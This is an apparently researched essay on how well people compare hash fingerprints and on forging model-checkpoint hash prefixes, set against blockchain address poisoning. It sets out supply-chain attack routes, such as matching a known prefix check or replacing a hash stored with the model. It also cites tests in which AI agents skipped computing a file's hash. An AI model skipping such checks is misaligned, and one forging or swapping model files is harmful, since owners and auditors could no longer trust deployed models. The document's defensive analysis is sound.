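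Changing the format can make mismatches easier to notice, but it doesn't make a forgery harder to produce, because all six formats carry the same number of bits. Participants still tended to think the more complicated formats, hexadecimal and Base32, were more secure.

Spacing seems to matter less than format. In a second experiment with 400 people, Dechand and colleagues showed hexadecimal fingerprints either without spaces or in groups of two to eight characters, and found no significant difference in how many near-matches people missed. Groups of three or four were the quickest to compare, but the fastest and slowest arrangements differed by only 3.3 seconds.

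People probably miss more near-matches in everyday use than they did in the main experiment. Another 931 people started the task and gave up, mostly after the first few comparisons, so those who finished may have been unusually patient. The researchers also excluded the few answers that took less than two seconds, which could have removed some careless mistakes. Near-matches made up a tenth of the comparisons. In a trial run, participants who saw near-matches more often became more alert and caught more of them, so people who rarely see one may do worse.

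Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) found a much wider range of attack success rates in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* They gave each of 661 people fingerprints in one of eight formats, some of them pictures, and simulated an attack. The attack succeeded 6 per cent of the time in the best arrangement and 72 per cent in the worst. Pictures were quick and intuitive to compare, but some worked much better than others. Asking people to pick the matching fingerprint from several options worked poorly.

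*hexadecimal sucks* (Cipriani, 2024) describes another format, in which a hash is written as a series of imaginary couples, each with two first names, a shared surname and a city. With lists of 131,072 first names, 524,288 surnames and 2,048 cities, one couple represents 17 + 17 + 19 + 11 = 64 bits, so four couples represent a full SHA-256 hash. Names may be easier to remember than hexadecimal characters, but the poor result for the PGP list shows that words do not guarantee better detection.

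### More characters, more mistakes

Longer strings are harder to forge but also harder to compare. Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie measured how length affects comparison in a University of York study, *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*. They asked 162 Mechanical Turk participants to compare strings of 20, 40 or 60 decimal digits, split into five-digit groups. The 60-digit version copied the format that the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp use.

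Each participant saw strings of only one length and made 20 comparisons: 12 identical pairs, four random pairs and four near-matches. In a near-match, only the group of five digits just after the midpoint differed.

| Length | Near-matches accepted | Participants who caught all four | Participants who missed all four | Median time for identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 72% | 6% | 5.7 seconds |
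| 40 digits | 30.9% | 55% | 22% | 7.7 seconds |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 39% | 31% | 10.7 seconds |

People rarely made the opposite mistake, rejecting between 0.9 and 2.7 per cent of identical pairs, depending on length. They took just over three seconds to judge random pairs at every length, because they stopped as soon as they saw a difference. Turner and colleagues had excluded anyone who accepted a random pair, so the 43.5 per cent comes from people who were paying at least some attention.

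As in Lausanne, participants tended to be either careful or careless throughout. With 60 digits, 17 of the 54 missed all four near-matches and accounted for 72 per cent of the mistakes. The average therefore describes few participants well.

The results do not isolate the effect of length, because the near-matches always differed in five digits. That is a quarter of a 20-digit string but only a twelfth of a 60-digit one, so the longer pairs were also more alike. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the position of the different group within its line also varied.

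The researchers use the results to estimate how much security people lose by comparing carelessly. A forger trying to fool a WhatsApp user has to match 30 of the 60 digits, because the other 30 come from the user's own key. The app also repeats its hash 5,200 times, which slows each attempt and brings the strength to about 112 bits. If the forger accepts fooling only roughly 40 per cent of people, one group of five digits can be wrong. That makes the search 10^5 times shorter and reduces the strength to about 96 bits.

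The students in Lausanne who missed the false hash had overlooked 44 characters, which reduced their protection from 256 bits to at most 80.

The next table compares the results for different lengths. It includes a 2009 experiment in which Kainda and colleagues asked 30 people to compare six-digit strings. The figures for that experiment and for Tan and colleagues' 48 digits come from the York study's review of earlier work.

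| Study | String compared | Share of the string that differed | Near-matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kainda and colleagues | 6 digits | – | 0% |
| York study | 20 digits | 25% | 13.2% |
| Dechand and colleagues | 28 hexadecimal characters | 29% | 10.4% |
| Dechand and colleagues | 34 digits | About 29% | 6.3% |
| York study | 40 digits | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| Tan and colleagues | 48 digits | – | 35% |
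| York study | 60 digits | 8% | 43.5% |
| Meylan and colleagues | 64 hexadecimal characters | 69% | 38% |

Longer strings generally led to more mistakes, although the experiments differed too much to show reliably how mistakes increase with length. Participants in the study by Dechand and colleagues did unusually well. Turner and colleagues suggest that they were particularly attentive, since they also took longer. In the Lausanne experiment, more than two-thirds of the characters were wrong, yet 38 per cent of the students did not notice, because the characters they looked at were right.

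None of these studies tested the 8- or 12-character prefixes that people use for models. The results for short strings suggest that most people would compare eight characters correctly. But even someone who compared them perfectly would accept a forged file with the same prefix. Comparing the whole hash offers far more protection in principle, but the experiments suggest that many people would not read all of it.

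### Whether professional auditors would do better

The participants were students and online volunteers with little reason to care about the result. An auditor checking a model has a professional duty to get it right, and may have a written procedure and more time.

In *Useability of public-key fingerprints*, a 2014 mailing-list thread, one contributor argued that people who care enough to use fingerprints will manage with any reasonable length or format. Another replied that such people would do some checking, but that almost nobody would rigorously compare all 40 characters of every key. The first contributor answered with examples of near-matches and said they were fairly easy to tell apart. That may be true for someone looking for a difference, but a person doing a routine check expects the strings to match.

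Turner and colleagues report that in 2011 Peter Gutmann asked two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users whether anyone had ever checked the key of a server they connected to against a separate source. The staff could not remember or find a record of a single case. This evidence concerns whether people check at all rather than how well they do it. Still, both it and the Lausanne result for students who knew about checksums suggest that technical knowledge alone does not lead people to check.

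Online participants are not necessarily worse at the task than professionals. Dechand and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be more comfortable with technology than the general population and better at visual and textual tasks. However, some click through studies just to collect the fee. *Studying verification of fingerprints*, a post about how to design such experiments, also warns that these workers might not represent real users. It agrees with others that a realistic experiment able to tell the formats apart was not feasible.

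The rarity of forgeries is probably a bigger problem for auditors than a lack of skill. Participants in these experiments saw several mismatches within minutes, while an auditor could compare hashes for years without seeing one. People in Dechand and colleagues' trial run became more alert when near-matches were common, so even a conscientious auditor may become less careful over time.

The experiments therefore do not establish an error rate for auditors, but they give little reason to assume it is close to zero. An organisation that must rely on people could have two of them compare each hash independently. If each missed 43.5 per cent of near-matches, as in the York study's longest condition, both would miss about 19 per cent. This assumes the two are no more alike than people chosen at random, which may not be true of colleagues with the same training and habits.

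### Recent studies and AI agents

There appears to be no published study of how people compare the hashes of AI models. Recent work on a related check suggests that people still examine only part of what they are shown. In *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026), researchers asked 30 people to confirm a contact's identity by looking at linked social media profiles instead of comparing a fingerprint. Twenty-eight (93 per cent) accepted counterfeit profiles. They spent almost the same time on counterfeit and genuine profiles, about 31 seconds, and none reported suspecting the counterfeits. Most relied on the profile picture, which was the same in both.

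That experiment tested whether people recognise a profile, so its figures don't directly measure how people compare hashes. But the participants made a mistake similar to that of the students in Lausanne, accepting the whole after checking the most prominent part. Cryptocurrency users do the same when they identify an address by its first and last characters, which Pahari and colleagues call common.

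*Ember* (2026) describes an encrypted messaging system that shows users a fixed-length prefix of a SHA-256 hash, which they can compare aloud or through another channel. By default, the system accepts the first key it receives and alerts the user only if that key later changes, so a user who never checks the first key could miss that it had been substituted.

AI agents could do some of this work, since an agent can run a program that compares every character. But an agent that decides for itself whether to run the check can skip it, just as a person can. *Step-Zero Attack* (2026) reports tests in which agents had a file's expected hash but computed its actual hash in 37 of 42 runs in one setting and 23 of 42 in another.

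## Where model hashes differ from blockchain addresses

Address poisoning shows that forgers can profit when people compare only part of a hash. But models differ from blockchain addresses in several ways, some of which help the verifier (the person or program that checks the model) and some of which help the forger.

| Difference | Blockchain address | AI model | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
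| Number of targets | Any of about a million addresses | Usually one audited checkpoint | Verifier |
| Needed besides the match | A private key, which comes with every match | A model that works well enough to go unnoticed | Verifier, slightly |
| What a full match establishes | Who will receive the money | Which file it is, but not what software runs it | Forger |
| Route to the victim | Anyone can add to a transaction history | Requires control of a host or deployment | Verifier, against outsiders |
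| Characters compared | Usually both ends | Usually only the start | Forger |
| Reversing the error | Nobody can reverse a payment | The owner can reload the right file but cannot undo the effects | Both, in part |
| Time per trial | Very short | Long if each trial hashes a whole file | Neither can rely on it |
| Legitimate changes | One key always gives the same address | Conversion, compression and edited metadata change the hash | Forger |

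### One checkpoint instead of a million addresses

The largest groups of address thieves could use a match with any of about a million addresses, while a forger who wants to replace one audited checkpoint has to match that checkpoint's recorded hash. A verifier can therefore check about five fewer characters for the same protection.

Verifiers can lose part of this advantage by accepting too many hashes. In *PDE-OBS*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) released several hundred small models that predict physical processes such as heat flow, in a deposit containing 6,477 files with declared hashes. If a program accepted any file whose hash prefix matched any of these, a forger's search would be 6,477 times shorter, as if the prefix had lost about three characters. A program can avoid this by comparing each file only with the hash declared for it.

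Failure also costs address thieves very little. Tsuchiya and colleagues estimated that one poisoning transfer costs about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on BSC, and they saw thieves put more than 100 transfers into a single transaction. But someone who fails to replace a model may alert its owner and lose access to the server. This difference also helps the verifier, but only if somebody investigates failed checks.

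### A match that also has to work

An Ethereum address comes from a private key, the secret number that lets its owner spend the money at that address. A thief searches for a lookalike address by generating private keys and computing the address for each, so the thief already has the key to any lookalike they find and can spend whatever is sent there.

A forged checkpoint has to load in the victim's software and answer well enough to avoid suspicion, so a poorly made one may be noticed. In *Inconsistent version and branch*, on Hugging Face, cathie described a model that ran perfectly for cathie but not for a colleague. They found that their copies had different SHA-256 hashes, one beginning with 1c and the other with 8a. The colleague's hash matched the one on the model's page. Cathie's matched a file on a branch (a parallel version of the repository) that the page did not show.

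They compared the hashes only because one copy had failed. A substitute that worked normally might give nobody a reason to check. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that failures in AI systems are often subtle and can require monitoring over many interactions to find. The duplicate Pythia checkpoints loaded normally, and Xun found them only by hashing.

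The need for a working model is therefore weak protection. Attackers must be skilled at modifying models, but this requirement does not make a matching prefix any rarer.

If all 64 characters of a model's hash match, the file is the audited one, but its behaviour may still depend on the software that runs it. A full match is more conclusive for a blockchain address, because if all 40 characters are right, the money goes to the account that the payer intended.

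*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that addresses part of this problem. The tool records a model's SHA-256 hash along with the versions of Python and the relevant software packages, then checks them all before loading the file. In 14 test scenarios, it correctly distinguished changes to relevant packages from changes to unrelated ones. Dhekne points out that a new package version does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. But a forger who can tamper with the surrounding software may not need to touch the weights, and a hash of the weights would not reveal the tampering.

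### Getting the substitute to the victim

Anyone can add an entry to an Ethereum user's transaction history. The thief in Tsuchiya and colleagues' threat model cannot influence the victim's wallet software and knows only public information.

A model forger needs more access than an address forger, because they have to control a place the file passes through, such as the publisher's account, the website that distributes the model or the server that runs it. For this reason, Spoczynski and Melara treat model repositories, storage systems and outside conversion services as untrusted. CoSAI also considers insiders, who could alter a model between training and publication, so it recommends signing a model as early as possible and sees value in signing it again at publication.

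This barrier excludes most of the people who could attempt address poisoning, so it helps the verifier against outsiders, but not against someone who already has access. In an audit, that may be the company that runs the model. The provider of a hosted model can also report the recorded hash without creating a model that matches it.

A forger who controls the host can also avoid the hash check if the reference hash is stored beside the model, by replacing both. Dhekne's tool can protect its record with a secret key, but tests confirmed two expected gaps. Anyone with the key can forge a valid record, and an attacker can restore an old model together with its old, genuine record. A verifier who keeps the full hash of the audited version elsewhere could detect both attacks.

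Once a substitute model is running, it answers every user's requests until somebody notices. An address thief has to wait for the victim to pay again and choose the wrong address, which rarely happens. For an attacker, this difference partly makes up for the difficulty of getting access to replace the model.

### Both ends or only the start

Wallets usually shorten an address to its first and last characters, while model labels usually show only the start of a hash. Research papers sometimes print even fewer characters. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a study of language models that help manage faulty servers, identifies 15 model files by their repository, download date and a seven-character revision. These details are enough to tell a reader which version the researchers used.

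Characters at the end of a hash are no harder to match than characters at the start. But wallets and explorers shorten blockchain addresses in different ways, so a thief cannot be sure which characters a victim will see. By contrast, if a company's written procedure is to compare the first 12 characters of a model's hash, a forger who knows this can check whether a file will pass before delivering it.

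People who see the whole hash may glance at the end as well as the start, as some of the careless students in the Lausanne experiment did. A label that shows only the start removes that small chance of noticing a difference.

### Undoing the mistake

A blockchain payment can't be reversed, but a company that discovers a substituted model can shut it down and load the right file if it kept a copy or can download one.

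However, reloading the file does not undo what the substitute has already done. CoSAI warns that attackers could use a tampered model to steal data, misuse its access to other systems or set off further failures. The company would have to work out which answers and actions came from the substitute, which would be difficult if nobody knew when the swap happened.

A person who pays the wrong address is likely to find out when the intended recipient asks for the money, and the public ledger shows where it went. A company whose model has been replaced may get no warning. The company could have each server log the full hash whenever it loads a model, which would make a later investigation easier. Even if staff compared only a prefix, the log would show when the rest of the hash changed.

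### How long it takes to hash a model

Hashing a public key takes a tiny fraction of a second. Hashing a checkpoint takes longer because the program has to read the whole file, but published measurements suggest hashing is practical even for very large models.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing takes about 2.5 seconds for a Llama model with one billion parameters and about 15 seconds for one with eight billion, on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. These times include the optimizer state, extra numbers that training software keeps to update the weights, which takes up twice as much space as the weights. At four bytes per number, the larger model's weights and optimizer state total about 96 gigabytes.

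Spoczynski and Melara give a much longer time, "several minutes" for 100 gigabytes, and say that checks can exceed tens of minutes as models approach a terabyte. This is not entirely consistent with their estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Dhekne's measurements are closer to "several minutes". The tool took 3.3 seconds to verify one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes), and at that rate 100 gigabytes would take about five minutes.

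Hardware can affect verification time more than the size of the model does. In an early benchmark, Sigstore developers verified the 14-gigabyte model Falcon-7B in 1.8 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors. The same check took about two minutes on a machine with two virtual processors and much less memory. The developers ran each test only once.

The largest published test used a 2.2-terabyte copy of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, hashed it while varying the size of the pieces that the software processed. The times ranged from about 1,940 to 2,043. The output gives no units, but seconds would fit the other measurements and make the range 32 to 34 minutes. Schrock identified disk speed as the bottleneck.

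| Source | Data | Size | Time | Speed, in gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhekne | Test file | 1.07 GB | 3.3 seconds | 0.3 |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors | Falcon-7B | 14 GB | 1.8 seconds | 7.8 |
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | Falcon-7B | 14 GB | About 2 minutes | 0.1 |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters, with optimizer state | About 96 GB | About 15 seconds | 6.4 |
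| Schrock | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 2.2 TB | About 32 minutes | 1.1 |

Comparing only a prefix saves none of this time, because a program has to read the entire file before it can display any of the hash. Comparing the remaining characters then takes almost no extra work.

Slow checks can still create a security problem. Spoczynski and Melara warn that slow checks encourage operators to rely on a saved result instead of hashing the file again, and a saved result cannot reveal later changes to the file.

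Verifiers should not count a model's file size as a defence, because no hash standard guarantees a minimum cost per trial.

### Legitimate models with new hashes

A private key always produces the same address. If a payment address differs from the one a user saved, the money will go to a different account. A model's hash, however, can change even when its weights have not.

For example, before publishing the checkpoints of the 441 trained models used in the main PDE-OBS experiment, Xu and colleagues removed information needed only to resume training and metadata that could identify people. This changed the files' bytes and therefore their hashes, although the report on the release of 26 September 2026 records that the models' parameters did not change. Xu and colleagues published manifests that link the original hashes to the new ones, and they warn readers not to treat the two as interchangeable.

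Suppose an auditor had tested one of the original files and recorded its hash. Someone who downloaded the published version would get a different hash, probably with a different first character. The manifest gives the reason for the mismatch, but a person without the original file could not confirm it, because comparing two hashes does not show whether the files contain the same weights. That person would have to trust Xu and colleagues, who note that a checksum does not verify who published a manifest. An auditor who still had the original could compare the weights directly and add the new hash to the audit record.

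Converting a model to another file format changes its hash. Compression also changes the weights themselves. *The Entanglement Wall* could not attribute the differences between its compressed and uncompressed copies to compression alone, because it could not trace the compressed copy to its original.

CoSAI describes how developers can link the signatures of a model's successive versions in a chain that leads back to the original. A verifier could use such a chain to learn who made each change, but not whether the altered model still behaves like the one the auditor tested.

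Legitimate changes to a model can also lead people to excuse mismatches. Spoczynski and Melara write that a typical company may need to verify dozens of model variants a day. If staff often see mismatches with harmless causes, they may start to assume that the next one is harmless too. In tintinbananas's case, a difference in format did explain the mismatch. But if a victim accepted the same explanation for a forged model, the forger would not need a matching prefix.

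There seems to be no study of how often people excuse a mismatched model hash. The closest evidence is the field test by Meylan and colleagues, in which most students overrode a warning about a wrong hash. Staff whose job is to check models may behave differently.

Cathie was more careful, and searched for the unfamiliar hash instead of assuming that the two hashes were in different formats. Cathie traced it to the other branch and reported a possibly serious problem. Organisations can make this response the default by having software refuse any file whose hash is not on record, as the program used for *ASCENT* does. Staff would then have to explain a new hash and add it to the record before using the file.

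### No known case involving a model

A brief web search found no public report of anyone deliberately making a model checkpoint whose hash starts with the same characters as another's. The search did not cover news reports or the main archives of research papers, so it could easily have missed a case.

The documented mix-ups with Pythia look like accidents. Another user independently reported the duplicate checkpoints that Xun's software had caught. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* found that the wrong checkpoint in the one-billion-parameter series was the only one that had gone through a different release process. The cause of cathie's mismatch is less clear, but the two hashes differ starting at the first character, so it was not a prefix forgery.

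Spoczynski and Melara cite real incidents involving models with hidden harmful behaviour, poisoned training data and compromised repositories. None of these attacks requires a matching hash. An attacker has no reason to forge a matching hash if victims do not check hashes.

The lack of reported model substitutions is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Tsuchiya and colleagues note that a public ledger permanently records every poisoning attempt, whereas losses from ordinary phishing are hard to estimate because the data is confidential and the websites are short-lived. Model substitution is more like ordinary phishing, because it can happen on a private server and leave no public trace. A substitute whose hash matched the prefix would also pass the check meant to detect it. The available evidence gives no sound basis for estimating how often such substitutions happen.

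Websites that host models often store full hashes and could search them for different files whose hashes share the first 12 characters. An accidental match is very unlikely even among two million files, so a single match would deserve investigation. The search would cover only uploaded files. Organisations that run models privately would have to search their own logs.
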